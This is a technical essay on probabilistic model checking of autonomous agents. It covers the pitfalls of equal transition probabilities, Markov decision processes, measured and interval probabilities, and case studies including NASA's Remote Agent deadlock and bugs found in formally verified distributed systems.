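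A drone starts with a full queue of ten requests. At each step it either clears a request or receives a new one, rejecting new requests when ten are waiting. It eventually empties the queue with probability one as long as both events have positive probability. The average time this takes depends on those probabilities, and is 110 steps if they are equal but 6,108 steps if receiving a request is twice as likely as clearing one.

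Now suppose the drone never turns a request away, so the queue can grow without limit and the chain has infinitely many states. Keep the chance of clearing a request at 1/3, and let h be the probability that the queue ever gets one shorter than it is now. Either the next step clears a request, or a new one arrives and the queue has to get shorter twice. So

h = 1/3 + (2/3)h².

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and the smaller one is correct, because the chance of success within a given number of steps starts at zero and climbs towards 1/2 without passing it. To empty a queue of ten, the drone has to succeed ten times, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001.

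An empty queue is reachable from every state of this chain, yet the drone will almost certainly never empty it. The proof for finite chains fails here because a longer queue takes more steps to empty, so no single n and c work for all states. With equal probabilities, the equation becomes h = 1/2 + h²/2, whose only solution is 1, so the chance of emptying the queue would rise from one in a thousand to certainty.

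The drone graphs are finite, so the criterion applies to them. But designers often make a graph finite by capping a queue or a counter. If the real agent has no such cap, a probability-one check may pass only because of the cap. Raising the cap won't change the verdict, so the designer should instead watch how the average time changes as the cap rises. In the example with a clearing chance of 1/3, each extra place in the queue roughly doubles that time.

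### Chances, deadlines and averages

A probability strictly between 0 and 1 generally depends on the transition values, as do averages and the chance of meeting a deadline. For the docking drone, let p be the chance that a try succeeds. The chance of docking within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The drone always makes one try and starts over if it misses, so the mean number of tries m satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

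| Chance of success per try | Docks on all paths | Docks with probability one | Docks within five tries | Mean number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no | yes | 0.99999 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | no | yes | 0.969 | 2 |
| 0.1 | no | yes | 0.410 | 10 |
| 0.01 | no | yes | 0.049 | 100 |

If the battery lasts for five tries, the equal-weights model predicts that the drone will run out of power about 3 per cent of the time, but the figure is 59 per cent if each try's true chance of success is 0.1.

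Equal weights are too optimistic about a difficult docking manoeuvre and far too pessimistic about reliable parts, so they can't be relied on to err on the side of caution. With equal weights, the chance of completing a ten-stage mission without a fault, when a part either works or fails at each stage, is 1/1,024. If each part works 99 per cent of the time and the parts fail independently, the chance is 0.90.

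### Dividing the states differently

Suppose a drone's flight can lead to *done* or to *fault*, and everyone agrees that 1/2 is a fair guess for each. A colleague then splits *fault* into two states, one for the sensor and one for the engine, so that each can have its own recovery plan. The flight now has three possible outcomes, so equal weights lower the chance of success to 1/3, even though the drone has not changed. Splitting *done* into two kinds of delivery instead would have raised the chance to 2/3.

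This is a classical objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally probable when there is no reason to favour one. John Maynard Keynes, who named the rule in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), used the example of a book of unknown colour. The book is either red or not red, so the rule gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

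Keynes allowed equal probabilities only for alternatives that nobody can divide into further alternatives of the same kind. A drone model can hardly meet this condition, since a designer can always split a sensor fault into more specific faults, such as a wet lens and a loose cable.

A related objection is that treating all values of an unknown quantity as equally likely can give different probabilities depending on how the quantity is expressed. Suppose the designer knows only that the docking chance lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If all values in that range are equally likely, the probability that it exceeds 0.3 is 1/2. But the same range can be expressed as a mean of 2 to 10 tries. A docking chance above 0.3 corresponds to a mean below 3⅓, and if all means in the range are equally likely, the probability of that is 1/6.

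The drone that collects dust and takes photographs runs into the same difficulty. It succeeds only if it sends back the dust results, its third dust action, before it saves the shots, its second photo action. There are at least three ways to make "everything equally likely" here:

- If all twenty orders of the six actions are equally likely, the drone succeeds with probability 4/20, or 0.20.
- If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step to decide which job to advance, it succeeds when at least three of the first four tosses favour the dust. The probability is 5/16, or 0.31.
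- If each job also begins with two steps of bookkeeping, in which the agent collects its plans and picks one, then five dust steps have to come before four photo steps. The probability is 93/256, or 0.36.

None of these figures provides information about the real drone's scheduler. In all three cases, the yes-or-no verdict is that some run fails.

In a PRISM model of a Markov chain, the way the modeller groups outcomes into commands can change the transition probabilities. Each command lists possible next states with their probabilities, and if several commands apply in the same state, PRISM gives each command an equal chance. In an example from the manual, one command leads to states 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and another leads to state 3. The resulting probabilities are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. If the modeller had written three commands with one outcome each, each state would have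 had a probability of 1/3.

### Choices treated as coin tosses

Some branches in an agent's graph represent chance, such as whether an engine fails. Others represent choices that the language leaves open, such as which of two applicable plans to use. Equal transition probabilities treat both kinds of branch as random, with every outcome equally likely.

The retrieval drone has such a choice when its sensor and engine have both failed. It can either park or try to fly home, and only parking handles the engine fault properly. With equal weights, the drone in the model parks with probability 1/2. But an interpreter that always takes the first applicable plan would make the drone try to fly home every time, because the designers listed that plan first. If they swapped the two plans, the drone would park every time.

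The probability of parking is therefore 0 in the worst case and 1 in the best. A designer who read "1/2" might expect half the drones with this double fault to park, when either all of them would or none. Even if a probability of 1/2 were tolerable, it would not protect against the worst case.

PRISM makes the same substitution when a user estimates a probability by simulating a model with open choices. It selects among the options uniformly at random, but displays a warning.

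A packaging robot modelled by Archibald, Calder and colleagues in *Probabilistic BDI Agents* illustrates how much the choice can matter. The robot has to wrap two products before they spoil, one within 8 steps and the other within 12. It can use premium or standard wrapping. Premium wrapping always works, but with standard wrapping the robot drops the product 10 per cent of the time. The paper combines two rules for choosing the wrapping with six rules for choosing which product to work on next.

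| How the robot picks the next product | Chance that both products survive |
|---|---|
| Alternate between them | 0 |
| Finish the one that arrived first | 0 |
| Always take the most urgent | 0 |
| Pick at random, favouring the urgent | 0.03 |
| The same, but put products that are already packed or spoiled last | 0.51 |
| The same, but also count the steps still needed | 0.97 to 0.98 |

The plans and the products' deadlines were the same throughout. Archibald and colleagues left out uniformly random choice, arguing that it captures no knowledge of the domain. They kept uniform probabilities for the language's other rules, which is harmless wherever a rule offers only one next step.

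They also raised the chance of dropping a product from 10 to 90 per cent. When the robot always took the most urgent product, its chance of saving the first product fell from over 90 per cent to below 40 per cent. Under the best rule in the table, the chance of saving both fell by no more than 20 per cent, because the robot switched between the products more and used the standard wrapping less often as a result.

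In this model, a wrong assumption about how the robot chooses could distort the results more than a badly wrong failure rate. But this is a single small example, with deadlines so tight that the order of work can determine the outcome. The relative size of the two errors could easily be different for a drone with time to spare.

### Failures with a shared cause

Correct transition probabilities don't guarantee a correct result. Suppose engineers have found by measurement that the docking drone misses the pad on 10 per cent of tries. The retry loop multiplies the chances, so the predicted probability of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

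The loop's prediction is right if each miss comes from a separate gust of wind. If the drone misses because snow has covered the pad, it will miss the second and third time as well, and the probability of three misses is 0.1. In a mixed case, where snow covers the pad 5 per cent of the time and separate gusts cause the other misses, the probability is about 0.05, fifty times the loop's prediction.

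In all these cases the drone misses 10 per cent of its first tries, so the engineers can't use a record of first tries to tell the cases apart. They need to look at what happens after a miss.

The loop goes wrong because of the Markov property. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011), a set of PRISM lecture slides, describes this property as memorylessness, meaning that given the current state, the future is independent of the past. If the model has only one state for "missed", it doesn't record why the try failed, so every retry has the same chance of success. The designer can correct this within a Markov chain by adding a state for a covered pad, from which every try fails until the snow clears.

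Adding that state can also overturn a result that didn't depend on the exact probabilities. In the original loop, the drone eventually docks with probability one, whatever positive values the transition probabilities take. If the snow never clears, the drone can't reach *docked* from the new state, and its chance of ever docking falls to 0.9.

A model can also understate how often parts fail together when their failures share a cause. When two separately modelled components step at the same time, PRISM multiplies their probabilities. In the manual's example, one component moves with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.8, so both move with probability 0.72. A designer who modelled the sensor and the engine this way, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, would get 0.01 for a double failure. If both run on the same battery and it causes most of their failures, the true figure could be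 close to 0.1. When both fail, both of the retrieval drone's recovery plans apply, and the agent may choose the wrong one.

### Where equal weights are useful

If a tool requires a probability for every transition and the designer wants a yes-or-no answer about paths, any positive values will work, and equal ones are the easiest to generate. Archibald and colleagues stated openly that they assumed equal probabilities, and they reported no probabilities from the 2022 drone models, so it would be unfair to count the assumption against their results.

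The risk comes when someone reuses the exported file. PRISM will compute the chance of a successful delivery from it to as many decimal places as from a file based on years of flight records. Current versions of PRISM also accept graphs without probabilities, which can't produce a misleading percentage. The manual suggests checking such a graph before adding probabilities.

Equal weights can also help a designer explore a model. Suppose an engine fails once in 10,000 flights. With realistic probabilities, a designer who generated a hundred random runs would probably never see the recovery plan. With equal weights at that branch, about half of the runs that got there would include a failure, which the designer could check for odd behaviour. A particular sequence of ten two-way branches would still occur in only about one run in a thousand, so sampling doesn't replace the exhaustive check.

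Such a sample can't show how often anything will happen to a real drone. Any figure from it that appears in a report needs a label beside it, such as "placeholder probabilities: every transition equally likely", because a reader who sees only "docks within five tries: 0.969" can't know that the 1/2 used to calculate it came from counting arrows.

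## Replacing equal probabilities with choices, measurements and ranges

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities of the transitions out of a state has better options than making them all equal. Leaving the agent's choices open requires the least information. The designer can also specify the rule the agent uses to choose, measure how often things go wrong, or enter a range of probabilities where there are few measurements.

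### Leaving the agent's choices open

A Markov decision process models an agent's choices separately from chance. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has fixed probabilities for the next state, but the model doesn't specify how likely the agent is to take each action. A strategy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Once the designer fixes a strategy, the process becomes a Markov chain, and each requirement has a single probability of being met. For each requirement, the model checker finds the lowest and highest probability over all strategies.

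Suppose a drone has two ways to dock on its charging pad. The fast approach works 80 per cent of the time, but a miss ends the mission. The careful approach works 50 per cent of the time, and a miss leaves enough battery for one more try, by either approach. Let x be the highest chance of docking from the start, and y the highest chance from the second try. Then

y = max(0.8, 0.5) = 0.8

x = max(0.8, 0.5 + 0.5y) = 0.9.

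The best strategy is therefore to try the careful approach first and the fast one second. Replacing "max" with "min" gives y = 0.5 and x = 0.75, the result of two careful tries. Equal weights on the choices would have given 0.81, which the drone achieves only if it tosses a coin before each try.

In general, write δ(s, a)(s′) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The highest chance of reaching a goal is 1 in a goal state, and in any other state

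x(s) = maxₐ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′).

The sum runs over all next states. If the model has loops, these equations can have several solutions. Suppose the drone may also hover indefinitely before its first try. The equation for x becomes x = max(0.8, 0.9, x), which every number from 0.9 upwards satisfies. The correct solution is the smallest, and a program can approach it by starting every value outside the goal at 0 and applying the equations repeatedly. The minimum probability of docking falls to 0, because a drone that hovers forever never docks. A minimum of 0 may therefore reflect endless postponement rather than a fault in the plans. A designer can exclude such postponement with a fairness assumption.

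*Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) applies this to CAN. Wherever the language leaves a choice open, such as which plan to select or which intention to advance, the model has a separate action for each option. Probabilities appear only in the outcomes of the agent's own actions. In one example, the packaging robot has to wrap and store two products before they spoil. Wrapping and moving each fail 30 per cent of the time with a standard bag and 10 per cent with a premium one.

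| Result for the two products | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both succeed, worst strategy | 0 |
| Both succeed, best strategy | 0.6561 |
| Both succeed in standard bags, best strategy | 0 |
| Both succeed with at least one standard bag, best strategy | 0.3969 |

The two positive figures can be checked by hand. With two products in premium bags, four actions must succeed, and the chance of that is 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. With one standard bag, the chance is 0.9² × 0.7², or 0.3969. The deadlines therefore don't lower the best strategy's chance of success. It wraps the more urgent product, then the other, and moves them only after wrapping both. No better schedule exists, so a designer who wants more than 0.6561 has to improve the bags or the handling.

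The same paper models a rover that must run experiments at two sites and return to base. The minimum chance of completing both tasks is 0, even though every move succeeds, because the rover can drive to the first site, switch tasks before doing the experiment, drive to the second, and switch back. CAN discards plans the agent has tried, so the rover eventually has none left. The maximum chance is 1, but the first strategy that the model checker Storm returned included pointless driving, because detours don't change the probability. Archibald and colleagues removed the detours by asking for the strategy with the shortest distance. That works only if the rover is certain to finish, because PRISM and Storm treat the expected distance as infinite when the rover might never reach the goal.

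### What a minimum and a maximum guarantee

A minimum holds however the agent makes its choices, so it remains valid if the interpreter changes or the plans are reordered, but it still depends on the probabilities of the outcomes. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, translate a simplified BDI agent into a Markov chain if no two of its plans have the same trigger and context, and into a Markov decision process otherwise. The theorems for both translations assume known probabilities for what the agent perceives and how its actions turn out.

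A maximum shows only that some strategy achieves the figure. The designer has to build that strategy into the agent, and the agent must be able to tell which state it is in. A figure reported as a "worst case" can still be a maximum of this kind. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, modelled a home robot that serves a person with memory loss, whose movements they treated as random. They varied the robot's speed limit and the time allowed for serving, and reported a worst-case chance of success for each combination. The figure covers the worst starting position but assumes the best possible move at every step afterwards. It helps a designer choose a speed limit, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular controller will succeed that often.

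If the designer has no failure rates either, the model can treat faults as open choices. The minimum then covers the worst timing of faults as well as the agent's worst decisions, and will often be 0. The maximum becomes nearly useless, because it combines the agent's best decisions with an engine that never fails. Finding the agent's best result against the worst faults requires a game model, in which the agent and its surroundings have separate choices and opposite aims.

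### Writing in the agent's own rule for choosing

The range from 0 to 0.6561 is too wide to predict how a particular robot will perform. If the designer knows how the agent will choose, they can add that rule to the model, which reduces the range to a single value.

*Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) did this in an extended version of the packaging study described earlier, with deadlines of 10 and 14 steps. The fixed orderings still never saved both products.

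When the robot chooses at random with a bias towards the more urgent product, each product has the weight 1/(d + w)³, where d is the number of steps before it spoils and w is the number of steps the robot has already spent on it. The probability of choosing a product is its weight divided by the total. At the start, the weights are 1/1,000 and 1/2,744, so the robot picks the first product with probability 0.73. A step spent on one product lowers its d and raises its w by one, so its weight stays the same. The other product's weight rises because its d falls while its w stays the same.

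Under this rule, the probability that both products succeeded was 0.06, up from 0.03 with the shorter deadlines. The second product failed 72 per cent of the time, so Archibald and colleagues concluded that the weights favoured the first. Their first refinement, which put packed or spoiled products last, again gave a probability of 0.51, and their second, which then counted the steps still needed, again gave 0.97.

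This last rule can't be compared directly with the "best strategy" and its 0.6561, because the two studies use different failure rates. Here premium bags always work, and a standard bag causes a failure only 10 per cent of the time, when the robot moves the product. Even 0.97 is probably not the maximum for this model. The conditions printed in the 2021 version allow premium wrapping from the start, and the robot evidently has time to pack both products. With a suitable schedule and only premium bags, it should therefore always succeed, at a higher cost. Leaving the choices open in the model would reveal this, which comparing hand-written rules can't do.

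The figures also depend on numbers that the designers made up for the example, including the deadlines and the 10 per cent failure rate. With the 2021 deadlines of 8 and 12 steps, the robot always lost both products when it alternated between them, but with two more steps for each, it always saved the second. The figure of 0.97 also depends on the robot taking up all waiting products before it works on any. It fell to 0.90 when the robot instead chose at random between taking up a product, continuing a task and clearing a finished one, with weights that depended on its progress.

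The 2023 version also replaces the equal probabilities that the 2021 version kept for CAN's other rules. It adds explicit probabilities for taking up events and advancing concurrent steps, and gives the remaining rules for a single intention a probability of 1. A designer who adopts the method should check for branches that still have default weights.

The 0.97 applies only if the deployed robot makes the same weighted draws as the model. If a programmer later replaces them with a simple alternation, the figure no longer applies. The method can also be slow. In the 2021 study, Archibald and colleagues needed almost five hours to generate one graph of 697 states, partly because bigraphs have no built-in numbers and each deadline value needs its own rules.

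### Measuring how often things go wrong

Outcome probabilities can come from test flights, past missions or a component's error record. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line, and a controller steers accordingly. The researchers wanted to know the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

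Neither the camera nor the network fits into a model checker, so a table of errors, measured on 11,108 images with known true positions, replaces both. For the angle, the table divides the possible values into three bands and shows how often the network mistook one for another.

| True band | Network estimates 0 | Network estimates 1 | Network estimates 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
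| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. When the true band is 0, the network is right with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. It is right 96 per cent of the time in band 1 but 52 per cent in band 2. Equal weights would have made all nine probabilities one third. The model contains both the true position and the estimate, so the controller can steer by a wrong estimate while the model tracks where the aircraft goes.

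The zero in the table means that the network never mistook band 1 for band 2 in 2,101 images. The model therefore gives that mistake a probability of 0, which removes the transition. But if the mistake happened once in every 700 images on average, a sample of this size would still contain no examples of it about 5 per cent of the time. A designer who doesn't want to rule it out has to put the transition back by hand, with a small probability.

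Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the figures depend on the images being independent samples of what the camera will see in operation, and on the mix of conditions staying the same over time. They also treat errors in distance and errors in angle as independent, but note that a joint table for both would be more precise.

Rare failures are harder to measure because a test programme may not include any. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, combine observations with earlier knowledge. Their models use rates per unit of time instead of probabilities per step, so deadlines can be in hours. For events that occur regularly, the estimated rate is

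λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t),

where n is the number of events in t hours of observation, λ₀ is the rate expected beforehand, and t₀ is the number of hours of observation that this expectation is worth. Suppose engineers expect one sensor dropout per 1,000 hours and trust that figure as much as 500 hours of flight. If they then see two dropouts in 500 hours, the estimate becomes 2.5 per 1,000 hours.

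If nothing has failed, the estimate depends mainly on the choice of t₀. After 500 hours without a dropout, the same expectation gives 0.17 per 1,000 hours if it is given the weight of 100 hours of flight, and 0.95 if it is given the weight of 10,000. For one-off events such as a catastrophic failure, Zhao and colleagues therefore ask engineers only how confident they are that the rate lies within certain limits. The method then returns the lowest and highest estimates compatible with their answers.

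Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure that an engine fails at most once per 1,000 hours, and have no view beyond that. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the formulas give a range from 0 to 1.04 failures per 1,000 hours. Further failure-free hours will never bring the upper end below 1, because the engineers' statement allows a rate of exactly 1. To get a lower figure, they would also have to say how confident they are in some smaller limit. The result therefore depends partly on expert judgements that the designer can identify exactly.

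### Carrying a range through to the result

A single estimate doesn't show how much data it is based on. Suppose the drone docked in 36 of 40 test attempts. The estimate is 0.9, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.97.

In a parametric model, the designer leaves the docking chance as a symbol p and derives a formula for the result. If the battery allows two tries, the drone fails to dock with probability (1 − p)². The estimate of 0.9 gives a failure rate of 1 per cent, while the interval from forty tries gives anything from 0.08 to 5.6 per cent, a factor of about 70. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT, which computes a confidence interval for the requirement from a parametric chain and the counts behind each probability.

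An interval model instead stores a lower and an upper limit on each transition's probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey of models with uncertain probabilities, describes how to find the worst case efficiently. The probabilities out of a state must still add up to 1, so they can't all take their worst values at once. The table shows three possible outcomes of a flight and the chance of a safe ending after each.

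| Outcome of the flight | Range | Safe ending from there | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.70 to 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Sensor fault | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Engine fault | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The lower limits add up to 0.76, which leaves 0.24 to distribute. For the worst case, the program assigns as much of this as possible to the worst outcome. The engine fault gets 0.09, which brings it to its upper limit, and the sensor fault gets the remaining 0.15. The chance of a safe ending is then 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.93. Starting with the best outcome instead gives a chance of 0.986. In a larger model, the program repeats this calculation in every state while solving the value equations.

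Interval models can exaggerate the uncertainty, because each state's probabilities vary separately. Suppose the drone's chance p of docking on each try lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In a parametric model, the chance that it misses once and then docks is (1 − p)p, which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. If the two tries are separate states in an interval model, the docking chance can be 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second, or the reverse, so the range widens to between 0.16 and 0.36. The wider range is safe to report because it contains the narrower one, but using it may lead the designer to reject a design that is good enough.

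The survey's definition of an interval model also requires every transition that exists to have a lower limit above zero. This keeps the shape of the graph fixed and the calculation manageable, but an interval then can't express doubt about whether a transition exists. The same issue arises when the intervals come from data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) gives an algorithm that turns a perception system's errors into intervals, and makes them wide enough that all the intervals for a given true state are likely to contain the true probabilities at once. But the algorithm covers only errors that occur in the data, so an error that was never observed, like the zero in the taxiway table, gets no interval.

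### Agents with uncertain beliefs

An agent's beliefs can also be uncertain. In ordinary CAN, an agent either believes that its engine works or does not. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* extends CAN to store two whole numbers for each belief, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger, and takes no view if they are equal. New evidence adds to one of the numbers.

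Archibald and colleagues tested this on a submarine that looks for a pipeline, surveys it and reports back, with a choice of three depths for each stage. The minimum chance of mission success was 0 and the maximum was 0.81. The chance that the submarine ends up believing that it found the pipe, has a working thruster and sent the report was at most 0.73. This figure is lower because the mission counts as a success once the submarine has carried out the reporting action, even if the message doesn't get through, and the action fails at least 10 per cent of the time. Finding the pipe and keeping the thruster working gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and getting the report through multiplies this by another 0.9.

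The minimum is 0 because a successful scan at the "low" setting, the farthest from the seabed, only cancels out the submarine's initial evidence that it has not found the pipe. Each counts for three units. The tie leaves the submarine with no conclusion either way, so it has no applicable plan for the survey. By the printed rules, it therefore fails even in the 40 per cent of cases where the scan works. If the scan added four units, the minimum would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 0 therefore depends on one arbitrary weight, which a designer could mistake for a fact about underwater visibility.

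Archibald and colleagues chose evidence counts over the usual alternative, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent assigns probabilities to states it can't see directly. They argue that confidence is often hard to express as an exact probability, and that those models often take too much computation to solve. The drawback is that the submarine model represents only the submarine's belief about the pipe, not the pipe itself. The 0.73 is the chance that the submarine believes all went well, whereas the taxiway model can give the chance that the aircraft actually leaves the taxiway.

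The method also assumes that beliefs are independent. It adds up new evidence regardless of its source, so ten readings from one camera with a scratched lens count as much as ten readings from ten good cameras.

### Errors that wider ranges leave in place

A range accounts for not knowing a probability's exact value, but the model may still have the wrong states. For example, the designer can't learn from a range for the docking probability that snow can cover the pad, and has to add that state separately.

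Measuring probabilities also doesn't correct wrong assumptions about dependence. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1 per cent of the test images, and after a rejection the system takes another image. Their model gives every image the same chance of passing, regardless of earlier rejections, so three rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6 per cent. If fog caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next two as well, and the 0.6 per cent will be too low however precisely the 17.9 per cent is measured.

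A designer can sometimes put the range on the dependence between events. If a sensor and an engine each fail on 10 per cent of flights, and nobody knows whether they share a cause, the chance that both fail on the same flight lies between 0 and 10 per cent. The survey of robust models also covers multi-environment models, which contain several complete sets of probabilities, one of which applies throughout a run. One set could describe a clear pad and another a snow-covered pad, so that a miss caused by snow would make further misses likely.

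Changes over time are a problem when they move a probability outside its interval. An interval model can handle a docking probability that drifts between 0.76 and 0.97. But if the 40 test attempts took place in summer, and ice on the pad halves the drone's success rate in winter, the true winter probability is about 0.45. More summer flights would narrow the interval around the summer rate, so it would still exclude the winter one.

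## Comparing the model with the agent that runs

Model checking can't reveal a mistake in a part of the agent that nobody modelled. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent program controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of one week. Two years earlier, researchers had model-checked one part of the program and found several mistakes. A mistake of the same kind, in a part they had not checked, stopped the agent in flight.

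### The check before flight

Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and worked out the commands on board. Its planner drew up a schedule, and its executive carried it out by running many tasks at once. A third program diagnosed faults from sensor readings.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes a model that Havelund, Lowry and colleagues built in April and May 1997. The model covers the part of the executive that keeps tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needs the camera on enters "camera on" in a lock table, which stops other tasks from switching the camera off. A background task called the daemon compares the table with the state of the spacecraft. If a locked property no longer holds, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend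 on it.

The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand to 500 lines of Promela for the model checker Spin. They checked two requirements:

- **Release:** a task gives up all its locks before it ends.
- **Abort:** if a locked property breaks, every task that relies on it eventually ends. As a formula, this is G(property_broken → F tasks_informed).

Modelling took 12 person-weeks, and verification took about one week. Spin itself ran for at most 20 seconds per model, and each model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

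The researchers found five errors. One broke the release requirement, three broke the abort requirement, and one made some code run twice but did no serious harm. The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, but the detailed account uses the term only for the four that broke a requirement. According to the abstract, the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the errors.

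In the release error, the daemon interrupts a task just as the task is releasing a lock, so the task ends but the lock stays in the table. The programmers had protected all the code against such interruptions except the code that releases the lock.

One of the abort errors occurs as the daemon goes to sleep. The daemon first checks a counter and sleeps if no event has occurred since its last check. If an event arrives after this check but before the daemon is asleep, it raises the counter too late to affect the check, and its wake-up signal has no effect because the daemon is still awake. The daemon then sleeps while a locked property is broken. Havelund and colleagues recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code during which no other task can run.

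The researchers had simplified the program informally, without proving that the model kept all of the program's errors, so a pass would have been weak evidence that the program was correct. The counterexamples were more reliable because the researchers could compare them with the Lisp code, and every error in the model was also an error in the program.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft on 17 May 1999. As Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, it dealt with a simulated camera fault, made a new plan and started the ion engine. Around seven the next morning, the team noticed that the agent had not switched the engine off as expected. Two of the executive's tasks were waiting for each other. The spacecraft was in no danger.

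The two tasks, A and B, can deadlock. A waits for event 1 and then signals event 2, while B waits for event 2 and then signals event 1. Like the daemon, A checks a counter before it waits.

1. A looks at the counter for event 1. Nothing new has happened, so A decides to wait.
2. Before A starts waiting, the processor switches to B.
3. B signals event 1. The counter goes up, but no task is waiting yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
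4. B waits for event 2, which only A can signal.
5. A continues from where it stopped and waits for event 1, which only B can signal.

If B had signalled slightly earlier, A would have seen the higher counter and carried on, and a slightly later signal would have woken A.

Nicola Muscettola of NASA's Ames Research Center told the journalist John McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. Those runs would put the chance of failure in flight below about one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence, if the conditions were the same, but they were probably different. Havelund and colleagues explain that testers don't control when the processor switches tasks, and that the timing depends on the operating system and whatever else is running. A model checker tries every possible switch, however unlikely.

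Nobody had model-checked the code that failed, because the developers wrote it after the 1997 study ended. That study was also meant to evaluate the technique, and its team had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. Still, the 1997 results could have helped. The fix for the daemon would also have prevented this deadlock, so searching the new code for places where a task tests a counter and then waits might have found the fault.

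The team identified the cause by Tuesday afternoon and wrote a patch. Mission managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in the six-hour session planned for Friday. The unpatched agent completed that session and met the remaining 30 per cent of the experiment's objectives.

### Finding the fault afterwards

Havelund's group offered to help, and on Friday the Remote Agent team gave them the source code without saying where the error was. The group knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who received no hint about the suspected error, wrote a small model in Java. On Sunday morning Java PathFinder, a tool that then translated Java into Promela, reported the deadlock.

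The counter in the real program can grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so the group made the model's counter count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. If a task misses exactly three events, the model's counter is back at its earlier value, so the model can behave differently from the program. The group had not proved this shortcut safe. They later built a tool that replaces the counters with yes-or-no facts, such as "the two counts are equal", and uses an automated prover to ensure that the simplified program still covers the original's behaviour.

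The weekend experiment probably makes the bug look easier to find than it would have been before the flight. The group knew that a bug existed and roughly what it involved, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. But the experiment confirms that a model of this code exposes the deadlock without anyone having to guess the timing that triggers it.

Ordinary testing found many other problems. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) counted 580 problem reports over two years, most of them about bugs or requested changes. They concluded that their tests had focused on the agent's descriptions of the spacecraft and exercised its reasoning programs only as a side effect. They recommended formal methods for the reasoning programs because these can be reused across several missions, which spreads the cost.

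### Where verified systems still fail

A proof that covers the code that runs should leave fewer gaps. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with such proofs, which keep data consistent across several computers. They reviewed and tested the systems, spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, and found 16 bugs in all.

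| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server removes its old backup before safely writing the new one |
| Specifications | 2 | A check repeats the condition that leads to it, so it always passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

In four unverified systems, bug reports from a single year included 12 protocol errors. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But they take the absence of protocol errors in the verified systems as evidence that verification works, which is reasonable given how hard these protocols are to implement. They attribute the absence to redundancy, since a verified part fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and a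 flaw in the specification or the tool hides it, while in the connecting code a single mistake is enough to cause a failure.

To demonstrate one specification bug, researchers changed seven lines of a server so that it stopped filtering out duplicate requests. The changed server still passed verification. The server's developers replied that they had known the specification omitted this requirement and did not consider it a bug. Deliberately breaking a drone's plans to check whether they then violate a formula is the same kind of test.

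The build tool's bug was more alarming because the tool could approve any program, even one that asserted something false. A designer can guard against this by first checking a formula that must fail, such as AG false. If that formula passes, the checker's other passes can't be trusted.

On a drone, the connecting code turns sensor readings into beliefs and the agent's actions into motor commands. Remote Agent had a failure in this area during its Friday session, when a message about the ion engine was lost between the flight software and the agent. The agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state, though this did no harm that time. Bernard and colleagues write that the team had known about this weakness. Resending the values at regular intervals would have avoided it, but the team had considered that outside the scope of the experiment.

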